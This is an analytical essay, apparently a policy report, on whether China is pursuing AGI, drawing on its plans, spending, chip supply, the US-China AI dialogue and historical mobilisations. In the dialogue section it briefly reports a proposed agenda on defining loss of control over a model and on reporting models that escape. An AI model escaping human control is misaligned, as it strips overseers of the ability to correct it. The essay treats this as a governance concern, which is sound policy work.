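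The plan has one clause on AGI, which Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, translates as "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". The Chinese term is again *tongyong rengong zhineng*. She says this is the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI, and that the government's 2026 work report, which sets the year's tasks, leaves it out. She concludes that officials consider AGI a legitimate longer-term goal, and that in the meantime they want to get as much economic use as possible out of other kinds of AI.

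The planners' choice of verbs supports her. Chorzempa notes that they repeatedly call for China to "accelerate" the development and spread of AI, but only to "explore" AGI. According to Paul Triolo, another contributor, they treat very large computing clusters the same way, although a serious attempt at AGI would need them. They are much firmer about making better use of the chips China already has. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, describes three measures: a national network that sends work to underused data centres, tighter control over wasteful local building, and a push to move firms onto shared cloud services. These measures help spread scarce chips across the economy, whereas a race to AGI would concentrate them.

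The planners worry about foreign rivals. Chorzempa notes their military metaphors and talk of "fierce international competition". The planners want breakthroughs in core technologies so that China can manage without American suppliers. Their competition with the United States is over self-reliance and industrial strength. If Costigan is right that the clause on general-purpose AI is the closest they come to discussing AGI, they have written nothing about reaching superintelligence first.

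### Where the money goes

China's public spending on AI is hard to add up because much of it comes as bank loans, stakes held by government funds, cheap electricity and subsidised computing. The sums that ChinaTalk collected in early 2025 look modest beside American ones. The central government's much-publicised AI "megaproject" came to about $300 million and paid for dozens of small research projects instead of one large computing cluster. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised one trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years. The bank's chairman called large AI models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security", and every major ministry attended the launch.

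The Bank of China's programme comes to $28 billion a year, about 4% of the $650 billion that Chan gives for four American companies in 2026. The Chinese money must also cover chips, robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, and much of it is loans. The Skeptic adds that state banks prefer safe, mature technologies to speculative research. The Believer's best reply is that the bank named computing centres as a priority, so a good share may go to the machines that AI laboratories need.

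Comparing AI research with other things the Chinese state pays for reveals more about what Beijing wants than comparing a Chinese state bank with American companies, whose money is private. The Big Fund's 2024 round for chipmaking was more than 150 times the size of the AI megaproject, which shows that the leadership can find the money for something it has decided is vital.

Triolo reports that large Chinese banks began to lend more to technology firms in March 2026, with some banks aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%. This will help AI developers, but also many firms that have nothing to do with AGI.

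The clearest Chinese statements of ambition come from companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." So some Chinese laboratories are trying to build AGI. The state lets them say so, but it has not given them nearly as much money as their American competitors have.

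### State-backed institutes and local programmes

The state pays for some AGI research directly. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with support from the city government and the ministries of science and education. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Johnson describes BIGAI's task as long-term research on "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of a human. The city and the science ministry also began backing the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in 2018. In 2021, BAAI trained Wu Dao 2.0, one of the largest AI models of its day.

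Both institutes are older than ChatGPT, so the Chinese state's interest in general AI was not just a reaction to American success. But private firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, rather than the institutes, now build China's leading models. Beijing could have gathered chips and people around the two institutes if it had wanted to put AGI at the centre of its policy, but it let companies overtake them.

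Local governments have used the term "AGI" more freely. In 2023 the city of Beijing promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers and to explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI and helped run a contest that attracted more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who set up locally. In April 2025 Shanghai listed five branches of AGI to support, including "embodied" AI, which works through a physical body such as a robot's.

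Johnson takes these programmes as steps towards a national AGI strategy. ChinaTalk's Skeptic found that they mostly cover health care, public services, city management and self-driving cars. Both descriptions can be accurate. Local officials compete for Beijing's approval, so once the Politburo had used the term, they had good reason to apply it to projects they already wanted. The interest in robots and brain-like systems complicates comparisons of computing power, because a programme that isn't trying to scale up language models needs fewer chips. Such a programme might also produce nothing. The Skeptic describes the field as "littered with the bones" of research programmes that aimed at AGI and failed.

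### Military buying and limits on travel

The Chinese armed forces are already buying AI. Researchers at CSET collected nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts that the military awarded in 2023 and 2024. These are good evidence that the military wants AI but weak evidence that it wants AGI, because an army would want software to recognise targets, steer drones and sort intelligence even if AGI were impossible. Stronger evidence would be the military paying for the training of frontier models, or getting sole access to models that firms had not released.

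Travel limits are harder to explain by a wish for useful applications alone. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. Such advice loses Chinese firms customers and contacts, so officials must think these people's knowledge is worth protecting. I would expect a government racing for superintelligence to do at least this much, but many governments that were not racing might do the same to protect any valuable industry.

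### No public sign of a central AGI project

The AI Futures Project forecast that China would begin pooling its companies' chips in one national effort during 2026. In early 2025, ChinaTalk found no such "whole nation" push, and none had become public by early December 2026.

Chinese firms' behaviour during the year is also evidence against a secret AGI programme. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), for anyone to download. In the Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) call it the largest open model in the world. A government that had taken over the country's chips for a secret programme would be unlikely to let a leading laboratory make its best work available to Americans. Ben Murphy, a translation manager at CSET, also notes in the DigiChina forum that the Five-Year Plan gives leading companies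 "greater autonomy" over technical methods, partners and spending, even on state-funded projects.

The national computing network that Schaefer describes is the nearest thing to pooling, but it sends ordinary work to idle machines in scattered data centres. Training a frontier model requires a very large number of chips working closely together on a single job. By one estimate that ChinaTalk cites, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they ended up in many small and often underused centres. The Skeptic concludes that nobody with the power to concentrate them believed AGI was close. The Believer blames export controls, and says China would build such clusters if it could get better chips.

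More recent evidence on chips favours the Skeptic. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reports "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy. He attributes this to China's wish to build its own chips. Bessent was defending American policy at the time, but Arcesati had already described Beijing as unenthusiastic about the H200 and willing to allow it only for more advanced tasks. If Beijing cared above all about reaching AGI first, it would want as many H200s as it could get. It seems to have accepted slower progress at the frontier to support its own chipmakers.

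### What changed in 2026

Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. His premier, Li Qiang, had done so the year before, and the change to a more senior speaker shows how important AI has become to Beijing. In Chen and Gu's paraphrase, Xi said that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide AI development. This statement is weaker evidence of Beijing's priorities, because he was addressing foreign guests and a government racing to develop AI would have good reason to sound cooperative.

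In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly warned that hostile forces could use AI for "cognitive warfare against China" and so threaten its political system and ideology. VandeHei infers that the leadership fears AI turning against the Party more than it fears mass unemployment or an AI that escapes human control. Fear for the regime gives Beijing a reason to keep up with American AI, but also a reason to slow its own companies down. In 2023 it chose to slow them. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, ERNIE, that March, but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before offering it to the public.

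The planning commission, the NDRC, ended the year by talking about AI adoption. People's Daily Online's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026) reports that the commission told a press conference on 3 November that China led the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of its use. It cited more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, and more than 8,000 local clinics with access to online AI that reads medical scans. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that by 1 December the commission was saying that AI penetration in key industries was above 80%.

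The 80% figure is hard to interpret because Xinhua doesn't define what the commission counts as adoption. As recently as August, Chen and Gu had put adoption among China's larger manufacturers at just over 30%. Both numbers could be true if the commission counts an industry or a firm as soon as it uses any AI at all. Such a loose measure would also make the AI Plus targets easy to meet. Wang Ruomeng, a commission official, said it would next give priority to AI for mining, work at height and disaster response. Nothing on that list suggests that the planners are thinking mainly about AGI.

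### The talks with Washington

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China also agreed to new talks with the United States on the dangers of AI (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the two governments held their first conversation in September, as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

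The White House calls the AI dialogue between the two countries the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is misleading. Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House says both leaders agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's signature is therefore not evidence that Beijing is pursuing superintelligence or expects it soon.

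The agenda for the US-China dialogue on AI in November is more informative. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account, set out possible topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as a serious loss of control over a model, and on how quickly each must report a model that escapes. VandeHei's claim that China doesn't worry about rogue AI therefore looks too strong. ChinaTalk's Believer would add that people who fear such things must think very powerful AI is possible. They may well think so, but people can believe AGI is possible without deciding to race for it, and fear of losing control is a reason not to race.

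It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue at their meeting in Shenzhen, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a session of the dialogue. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Five days after the meeting, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. Neither government had publicly confirmed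 a separate session by early December.

### The two readings, and what secrecy could hide

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic made the stronger case, especially on government policy, but warned that its evidence came from early 2025 and could soon be out of date. The Believer did have some good evidence. Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Liang Wenfeng had met both Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's success. But hardware companies got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and the government's next work report promised wide use of large models but did not mention a push for AGI. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of the Party's science commission, said China would not "engage in unrestrained international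 competition", though the Believer dismissed this as diplomacy.

The Skeptic's case has held up well overall, though events since then have slightly strengthened the Believer's. The Five-Year Plan now includes AGI, and the state has become a part-owner of DeepSeek.

Johnson's version of the Believer's case is harder to test, because he expects Beijing to pursue adoption and AGI together. He would predict smart factories and AI in clinics, so they aren't evidence against his view. The useful evidence comes from cases where Beijing had to choose between speed at the frontier and something else. Speed came second when Beijing delayed chatbots to keep control of what they said, and when Chinese buyers passed up H200s in favour of domestic chips. These are only two cases, and one dates from 2023, but they suggest that Beijing ranks the frontier below political control and self-reliance.

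This evidence could mislead, because a government that had decided to race for AGI would not announce it and might encourage talk of adoption as cover. A few hundred researchers at a military institute could work on AGI for years without outsiders knowing. But a project big enough to compete with American laboratories would need a large share of China's advanced chips, and the state would have to take most of them from firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance. Those firms would then release new models late and have less computing power to sell to cloud customers. Because chips are scarcer in China, a large project would be harder to hide there than in the United States.

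Secrecy is also a bigger problem for Xi's conference speeches than for the Five-Year Plan. The speeches are for foreigners as well as Chinese, and he can say what he likes in them with few consequences. The plan has to guide thousands of officials, so the leadership would undermine its own goals by misleading them about its priorities. The leadership could still run a small programme outside the plan.

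### Signs that would tell the readings apart

ChinaTalk named two signs that would change its view: radical centralisation of resources by the government or major investors, and a change of tone in public statements. The evidence above suggests a few more. Signs such as rising AI use in industry, bigger chip subsidies and more mentions of AI in official plans would appear under either reading, so they prove little. The table lists signs that would differ between the two readings.

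| Sign | If Beijing is racing to AGI | If it mainly wants wide use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' chips | The state gathers them into a few very large clusters | Firms keep their chips, and the state helps to fill idle ones | Firms keep their chips |
| Best Chinese models | Laboratories stop giving them away | Laboratories go on releasing them | Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly |
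| American chips | China buys all it can | China limits purchases to help its own chipmakers | Few orders for the H200, according to Bessent |
| Official targets | AGI appears in the yearly work report, perhaps with a date | Targets concern adoption | One clause on AGI, with dated targets for adoption |
| Military money | The armed forces pay to train frontier models | The armed forces buy applications | Many AI contracts, but no known frontier training programme |

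Most of these signs have innocent explanations when they appear alone. A laboratory might stop releasing its models because it wants to charge for them, and China might order more H200s because its own chips had disappointed. But if the state took chips away from profitable companies, it would be giving up the growth and adoption that its plans now put first, which would be hard to explain except as a decision to race.

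## How fast China could mobilise, and what would set it off

If Beijing decided tomorrow to build a frontier model and took the chips from Chinese companies, it could probably finish a serious attempt in one to two years. Building a chip industry able to sustain the effort would take far longer. The timing of Beijing's decision is the hardest part to predict. It has faced several AI shocks, and so far has responded to each with something short of mobilisation.

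### The stages of a mobilisation

A mobilisation has five stages. Leaders recognise that a technology has an essential use, decide to prioritise it over other goals, and put an organisation in charge. The organisation then redirects money, people and materials, and eventually the work produces results. The times below are rough estimates for a Chinese push to the AI frontier.

| Stage | Likely time | Basis for the estimate |
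|---|---|---|
| Leaders recognise the use | A few months to many years | The Politburo mentioned general-purpose AI five months after ChatGPT appeared, but has still not made it a leading goal |
| They decide | Weeks to a year | A small group around Xi can settle the matter, but it must weigh AI against growth and self-reliance |
| They put an organisation in charge | One to three months | The Party's science commission already oversees the chip programme |
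| The organisation redirects resources | Six months to a year for chips China already owns; many years for a new chip supply | Installing chips is quick once someone has them |
| The work produces results | Six months to a year for a model | A large training run and the testing after it take months |

The last three stages together take between one year and a little over two, counted from the decision. The estimate for moving chips may be too long. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a Memphis building in about four months. China has plenty of electricity and builds quickly, so the slow part would be getting the chips from the firms that own them.

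The first stage matters most for the American lead because there is no limit to how long it could last. If Chinese leaders took three years to see why frontier AI mattered, even a fast programme would not deliver results until four or five years after they could have started.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By April 2023 the Politburo had called for general-purpose AI, and China's internet regulator had published draft rules for chatbots, which took effect in August. Beijing noticed quickly, but it started with regulation. The detailed AI Plus programme, which concerned adoption, came 33 months after ChatGPT.

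Xi himself was slower still. In a 2018 speech he called AI "a key strategic lever" in technological competition, but the Jamestown Foundation dates his next major intervention to April 2025, nearly seven years later and a few months after DeepSeek released R1. ChatGPT was released in the middle of that gap. Xi seems to have paid more attention to a Chinese success than to an American one.

DeepSeek's success also gave Beijing a reason not to mobilise. A private firm had come close to the frontier without a state rescue, which suggested that the existing arrangement worked. Liang Wenfeng's meeting with Premier Li Qiang did little to change that arrangement. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* points out that the next work report mentioned AI Plus, but the previous year's had too.

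The state has since become a part-owner of DeepSeek. According to the Asia Society, the company has no conventional business model, and its valuation depends partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite it. The stake is the closest Beijing has publicly come to fully backing a frontier laboratory. But DeepSeek is only one company, and it still intends to give its models away.

### Claude Mythos

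Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from the public and shared it with a group of mostly American companies so that they could fix their software first. The scheme, called Project Glasswing, excluded Chinese firms.

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected the first Chinese reactions, in which few people doubted Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run the same open-source programs and operating systems in which Mythos had found serious flaws. They said members of Glasswing could fix these flaws quickly, while Chinese suppliers would have to find them unaided. The analysts probably overstate this a little, since anyone can download a repaired open-source program. But attackers can study the repair too, which makes users who are slow to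 install it easier targets.

A writer for Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, argued that once American laboratories stop selling their best models, trailing laboratories can no longer distil those models or even learn much about how they solve problems. If this is right, a late start would hurt China more than it would have in 2023, because China would have less to copy.

Official concern built up over the next five months:

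- **June:** Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone, as Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports. Zhou sells security software, so he gains from the alarm.
- **July:** By the time of Shanghai's World AI Conference, the two countries were exchanging what DigiChina's *Forum* calls "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models".
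- **August:** Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials thought such models could serve as offensive weapons and wanted to know why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes. In The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, an account of the Bloomberg story, the officials are considering a list of countermeasures. The Next Web added that Beijing was not yet acting on it.
- **September:** The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. As Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes, he did not accuse anyone of using either against China. A day later the internet regulator issued new guidance that listed loss of control as a core risk of AI.

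Within half a year, this worry had spread from industry analysts to the head of the intelligence service. ChatGPT had come to the Politburo's attention just as quickly, but officials saw it mainly as a product to catch up with and censor, whereas they describe Mythos as a danger to infrastructure.

Beijing's visible response has nonetheless been guidance, diplomacy and possible retaliation. It has not announced any large transfer of chips or money to frontier laboratories. At the start of December, state planners were still promoting AI Plus, for which China had set up more than 30 national pilot bases to help firms apply AI, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

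China's hidden response may be larger than its visible one. Martin describes leaked documents that appear to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and perhaps for training AI to help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it "highly likely" that China will frequently use AI in hacking by 2028. The Chinese foreign ministry rejected that claim, as reported in Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026). Both the documents and the British assessment concern the use of AI in cyber operations, though, and a state can do a lot of hacking with models well behind the best.

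### Why hacking might move a state that forecasts did not

In AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, says Chinese leaders see AI as closer to electricity or the automobile than to a "god-in-a-box". Leaders who see it this way have little reason to hurry because of a forecast about AGI. Foreign experts disagree about when AGI will come and what it would do, and many of those predicting an early arrival have something to sell. An official who staked a ministry's budget on such a prediction would look foolish if it proved wrong.

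The danger from a hacking model is much easier to believe in than the danger from superintelligence, because the model exists and Chinese engineers can check the flaws it found. Dealing with it also falls to agencies that already have staff, budgets and a reason to ask for more, above all the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces. No Chinese ministry has the job of preparing for superintelligence, so nobody's career depends on raising it with Xi.

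The Party is also a target, and Chen put threats to political security first among his six AI risks. AFP reports that some Californian programmers claimed to have used AI to help make a worm, a program that spreads itself from one account to the next. They said it could have compromised millions of WeChat accounts. Such an attack would be a political problem for Beijing as well as a commercial one, because the government places such a high value on controlling information. Tse says that "warning shot" incidents, sudden jumps in ability and the automation of AI development have all pushed AI up Beijing's list of priorities.

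It is less clear that fear of hacking would lead China to push for the frontier. Anthropic said that some of Mythos's hacking skills emerged from general improvements, without deliberate training. If such skills usually arise this way, China would need a much better general model to match them, and the spy agency's problem would become a reason to race. But if a specialised model is enough, Beijing can respond with a smaller programme and leave the rest of its AI policy unchanged.

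Some Chinese developers say they are already close to Mythos. At the end of June, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reported on a Chinese model that rivalled Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities, less than three months after Anthropic's announcement. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* describes a Chinese firm that claimed to find flaws on a similar scale. These claims are about finding flaws, not the further step of combining several into a working attack, but an official could still use them to tell Xi that a narrow programme was enough. The most likely first result of a hacking scare is therefore a state programme for cyber attack and defence. A general push would follow if that programme kept falling short.

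### An American government project

The US commission that proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024 assumed that China was already racing. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, feared that such a project would start the race. His notes from two weeks in China, *Why a US AI 'Manhattan Project' could backfire*, describe AI developers with considerable ability but little money or political will behind them. When he asked people there what might prompt the government to act, most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile project led by the American state would do it fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance.

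Todd concluded that calls for such a project could easily backfire, and that Americans who want to keep the lead would do better to stay quiet and hope Beijing goes on as before. If Washington went ahead anyway, he thought it would need much stricter export restrictions.

This evidence is thin because it comes from private conversations in which most people had no answer, and the notes date from before R1, when Chinese leaders had paid AI less attention. The reasoning behind the suggestion is stronger. Chinese officials can dismiss an American company's talk of superintelligence as salesmanship, but they would find it harder to dismiss a rival government spending its own money. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* cites the Soviet response to the American atomic bomb as a precedent.

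China might also respond by attacking the project. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* summarises a 2025 paper in which Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned with Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks that an American bid for sole control of superintelligence could provoke fierce retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack. Sabotage would need no new chip factories, so it could begin long before a Chinese AGI programme had produced anything.

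Two US announcements have since provided weak tests of Todd's idea. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a national campaign to use AI. Zhang scorned it in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, an opinion piece in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, arguing that Washington was queuing like a customer for technology it neither controlled nor understood. In October 2026 Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Xinhua reported this in one sentence, without comment, in *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). A week earlier China's foreign ministry had said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

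No public Chinese project followed either announcement, but neither put the American laboratories under state command, so Todd's trigger remains largely untested. Beijing may also be harder to frighten than he supposed. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* includes the physicist Steve Hsu's account of a 2024 visit, during which he found a "quiet confidence" among Chinese investors and technologists that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise.

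American restrictions on chips and the machines that make them have already set off a Chinese crash programme. Washington began pressing the Netherlands to keep the best machines from China in 2018 and put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019, the same year China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts from abroad. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports an argument that such restrictions have unintentionally sped China up, though it notes that nobody can know how Chinese industry would have developed without them. Mythos combines this kind of exclusion with a visible threat, so it is a more plausible trigger than anything before it.

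### How long earlier programmes took

Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955, after American nuclear threats in the Korean War and during a crisis over Taiwan. The Soviet Union promised a sample weapon and helped to design and equip the main plants, but stopped helping in 1959 and withdrew its experts the next year. Late in 1962 the leadership gave a special committee, led by Premier Zhou Enlai, authority over all the ministries involved. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, almost ten years after the decision but less than two after the committee began work. Earlier mining, construction and research partly explain how soon the test followed, but the programme plainly went faster once one body could settle disputes over materials and staff.

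China tested a hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, only 32 months after its first atomic test. Theorists had begun work on it well before that first test, and the organisation already had trained staff, a test site and nuclear material. The lesson for AI is that a second programme can move much faster than the first when this much is already in place.

China's attempt to catch up in chips has gone less smoothly. The government set up the Big Fund in 2014 as part of a plan to bring the whole industry to advanced world standards by 2030. The fund helped the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker YMTC narrow the gap with foreign rivals. It also backed Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology conglomerate that defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went through a court-run restructuring. A local government in Wuhan supported HSMC, which promised very advanced chips but collapsed without selling any.

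In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the Big Fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and several managers at the company that ran its investments. In 2025 a court gave Zhao Weiguo, Tsinghua Unigroup's former chairman, a suspended death sentence for corruption. The fund bought stakes across an industry and had no single product to be judged by, so its managers could spend badly for years before the failures showed.

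China built its electric vehicle industry gradually. The state began a research programme in 2001 and large subsidies for buyers in 2009, and in 2012 it set a target of a cumulative five million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles by 2020. Some makers claimed subsidies for vehicles they had never sold, and the finance ministry exposed several of them in 2016. By the second half of 2024, such vehicles made up about half of new car sales in China. The state had spent fifteen years creating demand and letting many firms compete to meet it. This approach is closer to AI Plus than to a crash programme, and it suggests that China is good at spreading a technology even when it wastes money.

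### The lithography project

China's secret effort to copy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines made by ASML is the closest thing it has to a crash programme for AI. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year, about six years after the wider drive for self-sufficiency began. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

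China's chip effort is organised much like a wartime one. State media name Ding Xuexiang, head of the Party's science commission, as the leader of the chip strategy. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across companies and institutes. Former ASML engineers work under false names. About a hundred recent graduates take apart and rebuild components from lithography machines. Cameras film their desks, and they earn bonuses for reassembling a part.

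The project still depends on foreign suppliers. It salvages parts from old ASML machines, buys other parts second-hand through intermediaries, and uses restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Mirrors are the worst problem, because Chinese institutes have struggled to match the optics that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

Copying still saves a great deal of time. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV came in 2019. If China makes working chips in 2030, it will have gone from prototype to chips in five years, compared with ASML's eighteen, though a first working chip is a lower bar than commercial production. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China's advantage was that commercial EUV already existed, and called the rest "just a question of timeline".

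News from 2026 suggests steady progress but no sudden breakthrough. In July Reuters reported that China had started producing its own immersion machines, an older kind that uses deep ultraviolet light, and that EUV was still years from production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese. The source produced 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put the Chinese source three to five years from mass production. Jo (2026) was also cautious about Chinese announcements in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

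### What the fast programmes had, and what AI has

The two bomb programmes were fast because they had a fixed target, proof from abroad that it could be reached, a clear chain of command, and the necessary inputs at home.

| Programme | Fixed target | Proof that it could be done | Chain of command | Inputs at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1955–1964 | Yes | Yes | Clear from 1962 | Mostly, after Soviet help |
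| Hydrogen bomb, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Big Fund, from 2014 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Electric vehicles, from 2009 | Loose | Partly | No | Mostly |
| EUV lithography, from about 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | Only for some uses | Yes | Not yet | Power and engineers, but too few advanced chips |

American models give Chinese developers clear proof of what is possible in AI, and often show which methods work. Beijing could also create a chain of command for AI within months, probably by assigning it to the commission and some of the people who run the chip effort.

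Choosing a target for the mobilisation is a harder problem. China's first atomic bomb came nearly twenty years after America's, but it still deterred an attack. A model that matched the American frontier of 2026 might be of little use against the models of 2029. AGI is an even vaguer target, since officials would have trouble agreeing on whether they had reached it. Hacking is a much better one, because planners can ask for a model that breaks into a given system and test whether it does.

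Missing inputs seem to cause the longest delays. The lithography project has a clear target, proof that it can be reached, state direction and plenty of money, but it will still have taken about a decade to make its first chips. A push for frontier AI would start with the chips China already has, and its growth would depend on how many more the country could make or buy.

Mobilisation can fail even when all four conditions are met. In 1958 Mao ordered China to double its steel output in a year. The target was exact, other countries had long made steel in such quantities, the Party could command every village, and China had iron ore and coal. Villagers melted down pots and tools in backyard furnaces, and much of the metal was useless. Officials had reported tonnage because their superiors rewarded it. Nobody could fake the nuclear tests of 1964 and 1967, because the bombs had to explode. A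 hacking model is similarly hard to fake, but an order to achieve "AGI" could fail as the steel campaign did, with every province claiming to have achieved it.

### Would state command speed the laboratories up?

Central command might slow China down. Its best models come from private firms that choose their own methods and quickly drop those that fail. Officials would make these firms more politically cautious. Public AI services must already pass a government security review and register before launch, as Martin notes, and managers who answered directly to the Party would have even more reason to avoid risks. State money also easily goes to the wrong people, as the Big Fund showed. Secrecy would hurt research too. Reuters' sources say that Huawei keeps its chip teams so isolated that they don't know what the others are doing. That may be tolerable when engineers are copying a machine with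 known parts, but AI researchers need to hear quickly what has worked elsewhere. If the programme were secret, the laboratories would also lose foreign customers, who provide a growing share of their revenue according to the Asia Society.

The state could set a goal, supply chips, electricity and cheap credit, and let a company such as DeepSeek decide how to train the model. The state's part-ownership of DeepSeek would make this easier. A model built for the security services would also avoid much of the political burden, because the public would never use it, so censors would not have to vet its answers.

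I find the reply mostly convincing for electricity, which China can give to one laboratory without taking much from another. But chips are scarce, so whoever allocates them decides which laboratories can compete. Had Beijing made that choice in 2023, it would probably have favoured Baidu or one of its own institutes over DeepSeek, then a little-known offshoot of a hedge fund. Officials choosing today would know much more about which laboratories are good, so a late start would at least spare them that mistake.

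## What China could and could not scale up quickly

A Chinese push for the AI frontier would need electricity, buildings, money, researchers and a very large number of advanced chips. The chips need fast memory, and making them requires extremely precise machines. Beijing could find the electricity, buildings and money within a year or two, and China already trains many of the researchers. However determined the government is, China probably won't have a large domestic supply of competitive chips until after 2030.

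The times below are rough estimates for a determined Chinese state, counted from late 2026.

| Input | Position now | Time to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | China has plenty, while American data centres are short of it | Months, to connect new sites |
| Buildings | China has underused data centres | Up to a year or so |
| Money | American firms spend far more | Months |
| Researchers | Many Chinese researchers work in the United States | A year or two to attract some back, a decade to train more |
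| Chips already in use | The United States has about eight times as much compute | Six months to a year to pool China's share |
| New AI chips | Nvidia makes about 25 times as much compute as Huawei | After 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity | 2028 to 2030 for a large supply |
| Chipmaking machines | Only ASML sells the most advanced kind | After 2030 |

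### Electricity, buildings, money and people

China could easily power every AI chip it makes. Huawei, its leading chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. If each used two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, they would need three gigawatts. That is a small fraction of the more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity China added in 2025, even allowing for the low average output of solar and wind.

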